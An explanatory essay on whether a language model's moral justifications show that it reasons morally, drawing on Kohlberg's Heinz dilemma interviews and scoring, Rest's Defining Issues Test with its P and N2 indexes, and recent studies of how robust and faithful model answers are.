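# Can a Language Model's Justifications Show That It Reasons Morally?

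## Opinion, justification and reasoning

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or tell a dying relative the truth. When asked to explain an answer, a chatbot nearly always gives reasons, usually sensible ones. People may infer from these reasons that the program reasons about right and wrong. Psychologists have worked on the same inference about people since the 1950s. They wanted to know how a person thinks about morality, and they had little evidence except what the person said.

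### The Heinz dilemma

Much of that work goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who interviewed 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 for his 1958 doctoral thesis. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reprints the best known of the stories he used. In it, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half of that. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

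"Yes, he should have stolen it" is a verdict. If the interviewer asks why, the reasons given in reply are an elicited justification. Moral reasoning is the process by which moral considerations lead to a verdict. The interviewer hears the verdict and the justification but not this process.

Two people can both say that Heinz should steal, one because a life matters more than property and the other because Heinz needs his wife around the house. Kohlberg reports real answers like the second in *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, a 1971 conference paper. He told boys in two villages, one Taiwanese and one Atayal (an aboriginal people of Taiwan), about a man whose wife was starving. Many of the Taiwanese boys said the man should steal food because a funeral costs a lot. Atayal boys said he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him.

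Either person may also give reasons that did not lead to their opinion. Someone who talks about the value of life may have sided with Heinz at once because they disliked the druggist, and come up with the argument only when the interviewer asked for one. Psychologists call this post hoc rationalization.

### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg was much more interested in people's reasons than in whether they said yes or no. So his interviewers also asked whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he had violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg used the answers to build a theory of six stages, grouped into three levels. According to the theory, people pass through the stages in order without skipping any, though many stop partway. The sample justifications below come from Crain's account.

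| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A justification in the Heinz case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it and do not punish it | Wrong to steal, "because you'll get punished" |
| Preconventional | 2. Individual interest and exchange | It serves one's own interests, or is a fair deal | Right, because his wife "might return the favor some day" |
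| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives and meets the expectations of family and community | Right: "He was a good man for wanting to save her" |
| Conventional | 4. Social order | It respects the law and keeps society working | Wrong: if everybody followed their own beliefs, "you would have chaos" |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Right: "Life is more important than property" |
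| Postconventional | 6. Universal principles | It follows principles that are fair from everyone's position | Right: even the druggist would agree, if he did not know whether he would turn out to be the druggist or the dying wife |

The Stage 6 entry is Crain's illustration and not something an interviewee said. Kohlberg and his colleagues found nobody who reasoned consistently at that stage, and for a time they stopped scoring it.

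People at Stages 1 and 4 often give the same verdict and even the same sentence, "It's against the law." The difference appears only when they are questioned further. A Stage 1 child can add little except that thieves go to jail, while a Stage 4 adult can explain what laws do for a society. A Stage 1 child can also approve of the theft, reasoning that nobody will punish Heinz because he asked first and took nothing big. Kohlberg concluded that he could define the stages by the structure of a person's thinking (the form their reasons take) rather than its content (what they conclude and value).

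He also warned against scoring by vocabulary. Crain notes that people at Stage 4 also talk about the "right to life", but for them the right holds because their religion or community grants it. A scorer who assigned Stage 5 because of the phrase alone would be mistaken. The warning matters much more when scoring a language model, because its training text contains every phrase in the table many times.

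### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists assess a test's reliability and its construct validity separately. A test is reliable if its results are consistent, so that two scorers agree about the same answer, or the same person gets much the same score a week later. Kohlberg had others score a sample of interviews independently and found high agreement between scorers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after.

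A test can be highly reliable without being valid. If someone measured the feet of every child in a primary school twice, the two sets of numbers would match almost perfectly. They would also correlate with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but foot size doesn't measure how well a child reads.

Kohlberg's critics said something similar about his stages. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985) describes a charge made by the psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler that, among adults, the difference between conventional and postconventional thinking is really the difference between conservatives and liberals. Several studies had found that conventional Stage 4 answers correlated with conservative attitudes, and postconventional answers with liberal ones. The correlation does not settle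 the dispute, because maturity might make people more liberal, or the scoring might count liberal opinions as maturity. High agreement between scorers does not rebut the charge either, because they could agree perfectly while all measuring politics.

The Heinz case has its own weakness. If structure and content were fully independent, a person could give a postconventional argument for either verdict. Kunka doubts that anyone can make a plausible one for putting the druggist's property above the woman's life.

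In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) raise a deeper worry about interviews in general, which is that they assume people are aware of their own mental processes and can put them into words. They add that people in Kohlberg's reports sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher of justice he admired, while people in the reports of Carol Gilligan, who accused Kohlberg's theory of sexism, sounded like feminists.

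Language models' answers to moral questions can be unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If relabelling the options can change a model's answer, a single answer is weak evidence of its moral views. Reliability would not be enough, though, because a model could give the same justification about human dignity a thousand times and it would still be unclear what that justification measured.

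### How a model produces a justification

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. It writes all text this way, including moral arguments.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text is full of moral argument, such as sermons, advice columns, philosophy papers and forum quarrels. It also contains the Heinz dilemma, with sample answers for every stage. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news page, describes a *Nature* paper on this problem by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others. According to its summary,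 models have "essentially memorized the entire internet" and so know the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. The claim about the entire internet is an exaggeration, but models probably have memorized the Heinz dilemma.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good replies. In preference training, which follows, human or AI raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters judge only the text they can read, so if they like balanced and humane explanations, the model will learn to write them, regardless of the computation that produced its verdict.

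A justification written after a verdict cannot have produced that verdict. Suppose a model writes "Heinz should steal the drug" and the user then asks why. The model now predicts words that would fit after the verdict already in the text. The considerations it mentions may have played a part in the earlier computation that favoured "should" over "should not", but nobody can tell from reading the explanation whether they did.

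Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before their final answer. Each word of the chain becomes input for the words that follow, so a sentence about the value of life can push the verdict towards stealing. But the wording of the question may have made "steal" almost certain before the reasoning began, in which case the chain of thought only leads up to an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a model's stated reasons determined its answer. They test it experimentally, for instance by altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes.

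### Two accounts of moral reasoning

On one account, a model reasons morally only if it goes through a certain kind of process. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defined moral reasoning as conscious mental activity in which a person works on information about people in order to reach a moral judgment. This activity has steps, and the person takes at least some of them knowingly, on purpose and with effort. Haidt calls a sudden feeling that something is wrong intuition rather than reasoning.

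The definition puts the reasoning before the judgment. Haidt, a psychologist who thinks that most moral judgments come from intuition, also uses "moral reasoning" in the same article for the search for arguments after the judgment, which he compares to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. The definition's stricter sense is more useful for the question about models, since few people dispute that models can find arguments for a judgment already made.

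The word "conscious" is harder to apply, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a model, and requiring it would leave the question unresolved. Without that requirement, researchers can look for a process in which moral considerations lead to a verdict. The evidence has to be causal, so they need to remove or change a consideration and see whether the verdict changes. A transcript of good arguments is not enough, and neither is a strong correlation between arguments and verdicts, which could also arise if the model reached its verdict first and then chose arguments to fit it.

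On the other account, steps matter less, and reasoning morally means responding reliably to moral reasons from one case to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* recognises tacit as well as explicit reasoning, and quotes the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder on emergencies: "Sometimes we should not deliberate about what to do, and just drive." A driver who swerves to miss a child doesn't work through an argument, but the child is still the reason for the swerve, and the driver would not have swerved for a paper bag. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, a reply to Haidt's view, Railton (2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system behind intuitions learns flexibly rather than only producing fixed responses. If so, a snap judgement can reflect a lot of moral learning.

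May's test for AI is that a model should respond to morally relevant reasons and ignore the rest. When someone lies to their spouse, for example, it matters that the lie protects a surprise party but not that it is told on a Tuesday. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, make the same demand more formally. They ask for a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays the same while the morally relevant features do, and that can change when those features change. The evidence is therefore a pattern of verdicts across many cases, and they need no justifications to find it. If we rename the druggist or reorder the sentences, the verdict on Heinz should hold. If we make the drug useless, a respondent who was guided by the value of life should lose the reason for stealing it.

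A person can satisfy one account and fail the other. Kohlberg interviewed a high school senior, Bob, who could discuss the Heinz dilemma at length, weighing the theft against the wife's death and allowing for the druggist's "capitalist morality". Bob also told him that his moral judgment changed a lot with his mood. Bob may have really reasoned in that interview, but little of that reasoning may have carried over to the next one. An experienced nurse who always notices what matters but can never explain it would be the reverse case.

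Some writers set a stricter standard than either account. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. No justification could prove that a model has these qualities, so an argument based on justifications can establish at most a weaker claim.

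### Three claims

"The model's justifications show that it reasons morally" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model can make moral arguments, meaning that it can find the considerations that bear on a case and lay them out coherently. The text itself is good evidence for this claim, since skill at producing arguments shows in the arguments. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write scoring guides for 100 dilemmas, listing what a good moral analysis should cover, and compared them with guides by professional philosophers. The guides from three leading models included between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, with another language model judging the matches. Four much smaller models reached 81.2% to 86.2%. If a model small enough to run on a laptop gets that close, making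 the arguments probably takes little capability and is a weak sign of anything further.

Zhu and Lazar would dispute that last step. They define moral reasoning as four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. By that definition, their results already show a good part of moral reasoning. But a model can display all four abilities in an essay it writes to support a verdict it has already reached.

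Saying that a model's stated reasons determined its verdict is a bigger claim. The quality of the justification has no bearing on whether they did, since a model may have relied on a clumsy argument or stated an elegant one that played no part in its decision. Most research has not examined the question. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate machine ethics, reports that *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that only some evaluations assess justifications. Those that do typically check for problems such as inconsistency and invented facts, or collect subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

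The most demanding claim is that those same reasons guide the model in new cases and in its actions. A sentence about the value of life might change a model's verdict on Heinz, but the same model might give life no weight when the story concerns a chemical leak, or when it controls the valve. Libert and colleagues put nine leading models in charge of simulated tasks, including one involving a chemical leak, and none was coherent across all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed the rate of a given choice by up to 99 percentage points. People also have trouble meeting this standard. Kohlberg reports that when a national survey put the Heinz case to American adults, 75% said that stealing the drug was wrong, but most said they might do it.

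## Scoring the arguments people produce

Kohlberg needed a way to assign stages to his interviews that other researchers could check. *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*, published in two volumes in 1987, sets out the method he eventually settled on with his colleague Anne Colby. The interview is called the Moral Judgment Interview, and the scoring procedure is called standard issue scoring. The interview is a production format, meaning that respondents put arguments into their own words instead of choosing from a list. Anyone who judges how well a chatbot reasons by reading its explanation is doing an informal version of the same task, usually without a scoring manual.

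### The interview

The interview comes in three interchangeable forms, each with three dilemmas. Every dilemma sets two "issues" against each other. In the Heinz story, these are life and law. In the second story of the same form, the police catch Heinz, and a judge must decide whether to punish him or let him follow his conscience. In the third, a father promises his son Joe a trip to camp if Joe earns the money, then wants the money for himself, which sets a contract against a parent's authority. *The Measurement of Moral Judgement, Volume II*, the scoring manual, sorts its material under the same six issues: life, law, morality and conscience, punishment, contract, and authority.

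The interviewer asks for a verdict, then for the reasons, then a series of open-ended follow-up questions. Some of these change the facts by asking whether Heinz should steal the drug if he doesn't love his wife, or if the dying person is a stranger. They are useful because a respondent who has just talked about the value of life but sees no reason to steal for a stranger was probably relying on something else.

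Elm and Weber point out in *Measuring Moral Judgment* that the questions deliberately ask what someone *should* do, not what the respondent *would* do. The probing also looks for the best reasoning a person can manage, since someone who can reason at Stage 4 can still argue at Stage 2 or 3. Elm and Weber quote Colby and Kohlberg's statement of purpose, which includes finding out how people use their beliefs to "make and justify moral decisions", but the interviewer hears only the justifications.

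### From transcript to stage

Scoring takes 17 steps, which Elm and Weber divide into three groups.

In steps 1 to 6, the scorer breaks the transcript into "interview judgments", each of which must contain a claim about what is right and a reason for it. The scorer then classifies the content of each judgment by issue, norm and element. The issue is the side of the dilemma that the reason supports. The norm is the value the respondent appeals to, such as property or family ties. The element is the reason that value matters, such as a duty or the consequences for the group.

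In steps 7 to 14, the scorer looks for a match among the manual's "criterion judgments", which are sample arguments already assigned to a stage. Each is listed by issue, norm and element, with an explanation of the thinking behind it and warnings about similar answers at neighbouring stages. The scorer compares the respondent's judgment only with entries that have the same content, and gives it the stage of the entry that fits.

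Steps 15 to 17 combine the matches into a stage for each issue and then for the whole interview. The overall result falls on a nine-point scale made up of Stages 1 to 5 and the halfway points between them. Researchers can also calculate a finer score from 100 to 500 by multiplying each stage by the percentage of the scored material at that stage and adding the results. Someone with 60% at Stage 3 and 40% at Stage 4 gets (3 × 60) + (4 × 40) = 340.

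The full scoring procedure is slow. Weber wrote a shorter guide to the matching steps for use with business managers, and its scores correlated highly with those from the full procedure.

### A worked example

Suppose a respondent answers the Heinz question like this: "He should steal it. A good husband doesn't sit there and watch his wife die. I know it's against the law, and if everyone just took what they needed, you couldn't have a society."

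| What the respondent said | Issue | Norm | Element | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He should steal it" | (verdict only) | – | – | None |
| "A good husband doesn't sit there and watch his wife die" | Life | Family ties | Being a good person | 3 |
| "If everyone just took what they needed, you couldn't have a society" | Law | Law | Consequences for the group | 4, if a probe confirms it |

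The respondent's remark about the good husband is Stage 3, because it appeals to what people expect of a decent husband. "He needs her to run the house" would be Stage 2, because it is based on what Heinz gets out of the marriage. "He took on an obligation when he married her" would lean towards Stage 4, because it treats marriage as an institution with fixed duties.

The remark about society is harder to score because it sounds like Stage 4, but the respondent may just be repeating a phrase. The interviewer should ask what would be so bad about everyone taking what they needed. Answering "Nobody could open a shop or plan anything" would show some grasp of what laws do for a society, while "Somebody would come and take my things" would not, and would lower the score to Stage 2.

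If the model gives the better reply, half the scored material is at Stage 3 and half at Stage 4, for a score of 350, halfway between the two stages. According to Kohlberg's theory, such a mixture should occur only while someone is moving from one stage to the next. Two judgments are far too few for a real score, though, and a trained scorer might find a closer match in the manual and disagree.

### Taking the opinion out

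Another respondent might say that Heinz should not steal, because a good husband doesn't turn himself into a thief and shame his family. The scorer files this judgment under the law issue instead of the life issue and compares it with a different set of entries. But the norm is still family ties, the element is still being a good person, and both respondents score at stage 3 even though they disagree about whether Heinz should steal.

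This is why the scorer classifies content first. Once the entries being compared all support the same side and appeal to the same value, the remaining difference between them should be in the form of the thinking. *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) describes the answers as "purified" of specific content before scoring.

The procedure also removes much of the scorer's discretion, since the scorer only has to decide which entry an answer resembles, not how mature it is. A conservative and a liberal using the same manual ought to agree. But whoever wrote the manual still had to use discretion in deciding which entries belonged at Stage 4 and which at Stage 5.

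### Reliability and the twenty-year study

The main evidence for the system is *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment*, which Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published in 1983. When they interviewed people twice within a few weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores from two scorers working separately on the first form correlated at 0.98. These correlations are remarkably high for a test in which people talk freely, but the retest figures are somewhat inflated because the people retested ranged from children to adults. Almost anything that grows with age will produce a high correlation in such a group.

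For the study, the team interviewed 58 of the boys from Kohlberg's original group every three or four years for two decades, until the oldest were in their mid-thirties. (Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, count 84 boys in the original group rather than the 72 in Crain's account.) Scorers did not know a respondent's age or previous scores.

No one skipped a stage between interviews. In about 4% of cases a respondent scored lower than he had the time before, no more than the test's ordinary error would produce. Most interviews fell entirely within one stage or two adjacent ones, as they should if a stage is a general way of thinking. Elm and Weber caution that people tend to reason at different levels depending on how familiar a story is to them, a tendency called "story pull".

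Dozens of boys moved through the stages in the same order over twenty years, which would be hard to explain if the stages were arbitrary labels. The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers had built the manual from interviews with seven boys in the same sample, but the pattern also held for the others. Looking beyond Chicago, Snarey and Samuelson, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, conclude from later reviews that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups. They report principled reasoning "to some degree" in complex societies with developed school systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan.

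However, the study tracked how people justify their verdicts. A boy who talks about punishment at 10 and about society at 20 has learned to give different reasons. He may also have started to reach his verdicts differently, but we can't tell from the interviews whether he has.

Much of the case for inferring a person's stage of moral reasoning from their answers rests on their having given simpler answers as a child and moved up through the stages without skipping any. A language model has no such history to check. It can produce a Stage 5 argument and then, if a user asks, a Stage 2 argument in the next reply, so we can't learn anything from the order in which they appear.

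### How Stage 6 disappeared

The orderly sequence in the 1983 study appeared only after Kohlberg had changed the scoring. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues note that he kept revising it through the 1970s and 1980s, and Elm and Weber count standard issue scoring as the third generation of his scoring system.

Under the early rules, scorers found plenty of advanced reasoning among high school students. In 1969, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported that some of these students seemed to regress in college. They had sounded principled in high school, but now they said that morality was relative and people should do what suited them, which looked like Stage 2. Kohlberg's theory does not allow people to move back to an earlier stage.

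He and his colleagues decided that the scoring had given too much credit to what students said and too little attention to the reasoning behind it. A student who talked about conscience or the sanctity of life could score at the top without having worked out a principle. Under the stricter manual, much of the material that had once counted as Stage 6 was scored at Stage 5 or Stage 4, and some even lower. Nobody in the twenty-year study reached Stage 6, and the later manuals leave it out. Only a small minority of the respondents, all of them adults, reached Stage 5.

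One can see this as science working properly, because the new rules no longer gave credit for impressive phrases. One can also see it as adjusting the scoring until it gave the expected results, since the transcripts had not changed and a boy could drop two stages without having said anything new. Both descriptions seem fair by the usual standards of methodologists, who do revise tests that give absurd results. But a revision made to save a prediction can't then count as much of a test of it.

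Either way, Kohlberg's theory now had a highest stage with no one in it. Narvaez and Bock write that the lack of evidence for Stages 5 and 6 threatened the validity of the whole theory. Trained researchers who knew the theory well had credited teenagers with principled thinking because they talked about principles. This supports Kohlberg's warning against scoring by vocabulary, which also applies to grading a model.

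### A shorter test without dilemmas

Gibbs, who co-wrote the twenty-year study, later built a simpler production test, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure – Short Form, which he, Basinger and colleagues present in *Moral Maturity*. It drops the dilemmas, which critics had called artificial and poorly suited to children, some cultures and practical situations.

Eleven short questions take their place, on topics such as keeping promises, telling the truth, helping parents and friends, saving a life, obeying the law and sending lawbreakers to jail. A typical one asks how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, and then asks why. Nearly everyone says it is important, so differences in score come mainly from the reasons people give rather than from their opinions. A child might say that the friend will get angry and hit you, while an older respondent might say that friendship depends on trust.

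Gibbs's scale stops at Stage 4. He regards Kohlberg's higher stages as philosophical reflection, which some educated people take up and most don't, rather than as further steps in normal development.

In a trial with 509 people, from primary school children to adults, the scores of those who took the test twice correlated at 0.88. A smaller group also took Kohlberg's interview, and their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69. That is respectable, but it means that each test accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.69 squared is 0.48). Both tests ask people to justify themselves and score the answers by stage, yet they still rank people's reasoning quite differently.

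### Politics in the manual

Hogan and Emler charge that the step from conventional to postconventional thinking is really a step from conservative to liberal. If so, the scoring procedure may still let the content of an argument affect its score.

One person may say "It's against the law" out of worry about social order, and another out of worry about jail. This difference is supposed to be structural, but a scorer spots it by noticing that one person talks about society and the other about jail, which is a difference in content. James Rest, who designed the multiple-choice Defining Issues Test, thought that separating structure from content was not worth pursuing that far. In his view, the kind of consideration a person raises combines the two, and that is what researchers should measure.

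At the top of the scale, the scoring may favor some political views over others. Someone who argues that individual rights come before the law is moving toward Stage 5, while someone who argues just as carefully that long-standing institutions deserve obedience will probably stay at Stage 4. Emler tried to test this charge of political bias directly by asking people to answer as if they held different politics. Even Snarey and Samuelson concede that research with non-Western groups and American minorities has found genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's theory and manual do not cover. A scorer who can only match answers to the manual's entries will tend to miss those principles.

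Kohlberg's defenders can reply that people who give opposite answers to the Heinz dilemma can be at the same stage, and that politics is a poor explanation for how children's moral reasoning changes. A boy who moves from fear of punishment to wanting to be a good son has not become more liberal. That seems right for the lower stages, but Hogan and Emler were talking about adults and the boundary between Stages 4 and 5, where the twenty-year study had few people. The evidence is therefore strongest for the stages their criticism didn't address. The upper boundary is the one that matters for language models, because their moral essays tend to be full of rights and principles.

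### Articulate speakers

A respondent who can't explain a thought gets no credit for it. Elm and Weber warn that people scoring the spoken interview may confuse a person's reasoning with their verbal skill. Narvaez and Bock go further and say that a high score requires a logical and coherent explanation, which training in moral philosophy helps people give but everyday life often doesn't.

A world-class athlete who knows how to play can fail as the coach of a youth team because he has never learned to put his knowledge into words. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, use the example of a three-year-old who speaks grammatically but can't state a single rule of grammar. They think this gap between knowing and explaining is one reason Kohlberg found so little postconventional thinking. People had it, but his interview gave no credit for what they couldn't say.

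Weber compared two similar groups of managers, one interviewed aloud and the other answering on paper, and found no difference in their stages, so quickness in conversation may not matter much. The comparison doesn't settle the larger objection, because the managers who answered on paper also had to find the words, and managers are used to doing that.

The better defence of scoring the arguments people produce is that it avoids a problem with multiple-choice tests. Elm and Weber note that people may pick statements on such tests because they sound impressive, whereas an interview gives them no statements to pick. If someone produces a clear argument for a principle and can defend it when the interviewer challenges it, it is reasonable to think that they understand the principle. On this view, a high score is strong evidence of understanding, even though a low score is only weak evidence against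 it.

That defence works for people because they find arguments hard to produce, but it does not carry over to models. The athlete has a skill he can't put into words, whereas the worry about a language model is that it can produce the words without having the skill. Elm and Weber suggest, in passing, that Kohlberg's interview scoring might suit the speeches of chief executives. A model's answer is more like a speech than an interview with a schoolboy, since a good speech shows that someone could write it but not what actually guided the speaker's decisions.

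### Borrowed theories

In 1976 Kohlberg called the scoring of interviews "relatively error-free". Rest and colleagues object that different psychologists keep hearing different things from their respondents. They cite some respondents who sounded like Rawls, others who sounded like feminists, and others, studied by James Youniss and Miranda Yates, who said they didn't reason about their moral actions at all.

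Rest and colleagues suspect that people who are asked to explain themselves repeat whatever they have picked up from current psychological theories. If a psychologist then cites the answers that fit a theory as evidence for it, the argument is circular.

This is probably too strong as an account of Kohlberg's main findings. A ten-year-old in Chicago in the 1950s had not picked up the theory of six stages, because Kohlberg was still inventing it, and no theorist was teaching children that stealing is wrong because you get caught. Blind scoring also makes it harder for a researcher to select convenient quotations. The psychologists also asked about different topics, which may explain some of the difference. Gilligan talked to women deciding whether to have an abortion, and Youniss and Yates talked to teenagers doing community service.

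The objection is more convincing for educated adults, who have had the chance to learn theories of justice and care and who produce most of the high scores. It is even more convincing for language models, whose training data includes Rawls, Gilligan and Kohlberg's own stages. A few words in the question can lead them to use the vocabulary of one or another. Rest and colleagues addressed the problem with people by asking them to rate a fixed set of arguments instead of explaining their own.

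## Scoring the arguments people recognise

James Rest, an American psychologist, published the Defining Issues Test in 1974. It uses a recognition format, in which respondents rate and rank considerations that somebody else has written. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that Kohlberg compared the project to alchemy, because getting a measure of moral development from ratings and rankings seemed to him too good to be true. By 1999 about half a million people had taken part in studies that used the test.

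### Twelve considerations

The original test has six stories, including the Heinz dilemma. The DIT2, a 1999 revision, has five and replaces the Heinz dilemma with one about Mustaq Singh, a father in a famine-struck Indian village who considers stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it.

Respondents first say what the character should do. They then read twelve considerations, each phrased as a question, and rate each on a five-point scale from "great" to "no" importance. Finally, they rank the four most important.

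Rest sorted the considerations into three types: personal interest (Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and postconventional (Stages 5 and 6). He left out Stage 1 because the test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, and he assumed that readers at that level had outgrown it. *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall* (Narvaez and Gleason, 2007) gives the stages of three items from the Heinz story, and the famine story has a close equivalent of each.

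| Consideration in the famine story | Type |
|---|---|
| Whether it is natural for a loving father to steal for his family | Personal interest (Stage 3) |
| "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" | Maintaining norms (Stage 4) |
| "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" | Postconventional (Stage 5) |

Respondents do not see these labels, and most of the questions do not imply a particular decision, since someone can care about the basis for social cooperation and still be for or against the theft. Narvaez and Gleason add that the original items were things people had said while Rest was developing the test.

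### The P score

The P score is calculated only from the four rankings, not from the verdict or the ratings. A postconventional item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and any other item earns nothing. Six stories at 10 points each make 60, and the P score is the respondent's points as a percentage of that total.

Suppose a respondent to the Heinz story puts the question about values first, the loving husband second, the community's laws third and another postconventional item fourth. That earns 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5 points. Her results for the whole test might look like this:

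| Story | Places given to postconventional items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and the drug | 1st, 4th | 5 |
| Reporting an escaped prisoner | 2nd | 3 |
| Closing a school newspaper | 1st, 2nd | 7 |
| Ending a dying patient's life | None | 0 |
| Hiring a minority worker | 1st | 4 |
| Students protesting against a war | 2nd, 3rd | 5 |
| Total | | 24 |

Her P score is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%. It would be the same if she had given the opposite verdict on every story.

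Rest and colleagues found average scores of 23.0 among ninth graders, 28.7 among new college students, 33.7 among college seniors and 53.9 among graduate and professional students. The score of 40 in the example falls between the last two averages.

The highest possible score is 95%, because some stories have fewer than four postconventional items. For the maximum to be that high, at least 21 of the 72 items must be postconventional, so a person who ranked items at random would average at least 29%. The ninth graders scored 23%, which means they chose postconventional items less often than random ranking would, so their score doesn't show that they think postconventionally about a quarter of the time.

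### The N2 index

The P score also discards a lot of data, including everything respondents indicate about the lower-stage items. Rest's group spent years looking for something better and settled on an index called N2:

N2 = P + 3 × (H − L) ÷ S

H is the respondent's average importance rating for Stage 5 and 6 items, and L is the average for Stage 2 and 3 items, with higher numbers meaning more important. S is the standard deviation of all these ratings, which measures their spread. The second part has a weight of three because it varies less than the P score. Researchers then rescale N2 scores to have the same average and spread as P scores.

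Two people could each have a P score of 40, an H of 4 and an S of 1, but the first has an L of 2.5 and the second an L of 3.5. Before rescaling, the first gets 40 + 3 × 1.5 = 44.5 and the second gets 40 + 3 × 0.5 = 41.5. The first person scores higher because they rejected the self-interested considerations more firmly.

The idea came from an ethics course for dental students. About half of them moved from Stage 4 towards postconventional items, which raised their P scores. The other half moved from Stages 2 and 3 to Stage 4, a change the P score doesn't measure.

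Rest and colleagues tried dozens of indexes and judged each by whether it strengthened the trends they expected, such as higher scores among the better educated. N2 usually beat P, although the two correlate at about 0.95. But choosing an index because it produces the expected trends makes those trends a weak test of the index, as with Kohlberg's revisions to his scoring. N2 also did better in a new sample of 200 people, though part of that improvement probably came from another change that kept more of the youngest and lowest-scoring respondents in the analysis.

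### Nonsense items and other checks

That change concerned careless answers. Some people fill in the answer sheet in the shape of a Christmas tree. Rest and his colleagues look for four kinds of bad data and discard the whole questionnaire if they find too much of any one:

- The rankings contradict the ratings, as when someone ranks an item first but rates several others above it. This suggests random answers.
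- Too many answers are missing.
- The respondent gives nearly every item the same rating.
- The respondent ranks meaningless items highly.

The meaningless items sound lofty. One from the famine story is "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Such items address Elm and Weber's worry that people taking multiple-choice tests may pick whatever sounds impressive. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* explains that respondents who don't understand a real moral argument can't tell it apart from elaborate nonsense. The DIT2 scores these items with the same 4-3-2-1 points, and a total above 10 invalidates the questionnaire.

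To set the cutoffs, the researchers made up bad questionnaires, filling in some with random numbers and others with Christmas-tree patterns, and adjusted the rules until all of these were rejected. The older rules had been much stricter, rejecting 23% of respondents in the sample of 200 and 58% of the ninth graders, compared with 4% and 11% under the new rules.

The nonsense items detect people who are drawn to long words, but not someone who recognises that the sentence about the epitome of eating is nonsense and picks "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" because it sounds like what a thoughtful person would choose. Studies of deliberate faking can test whether people can raise their scores that way. The check also assumes that telling sense from nonsense takes some grasp of the moral argument, which is less plausible for a language model trained on billions of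 ordinary sentences.

### Knowing more than one can say

Rest's test began as an easier substitute for the interview. By the 1990s, he and his colleagues were making the bolder claim that asking people to recognise arguments reveals moral understanding that interviews miss.

Recognising something is usually easier than producing it. Rest and colleagues give the example of a telephone number from ten years ago, which most people can't recall but might pick out of a list of five. They also cite an experiment in which psychologists flashed irregular shapes too quickly for people to notice them. Later the participants couldn't say which shapes they had seen, but they preferred those shapes to new ones. They had learned something that affected their preferences but that they couldn't report, which psychologists call tacit knowledge.

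The test is meant to reach such knowledge by using fragments of arguments. Narvaez and Bock explain this with schemas, general patterns in memory that people use to fill in what they aren't told. If a man looks at the prices, orders, eats and clears his own table, most readers will conclude, without being told, that he is in a fast-food restaurant. Similarly, a respondent with a developed idea of how a fair society works should be able to fill in the argument behind "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" and rate the question as important. A respondent without such an idea should find the question vague and pass over it.

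Some evidence supports this account. Narvaez and Bock report that people take longer to rate items that do not match the kind of thinking they prefer, as one would expect if a schema were guiding them.

But respondents state a verdict before they rate anything, so they may favour considerations that support it. The interview has the same problem. Researchers can calculate a "utilizer" score, which measures how well a person's ratings fit their verdicts. Someone who rates the community's laws highly, for example, should tend to oppose the theft. But a good fit doesn't show whether the ratings reflect the person's reasons for the verdict or were chosen to support it.

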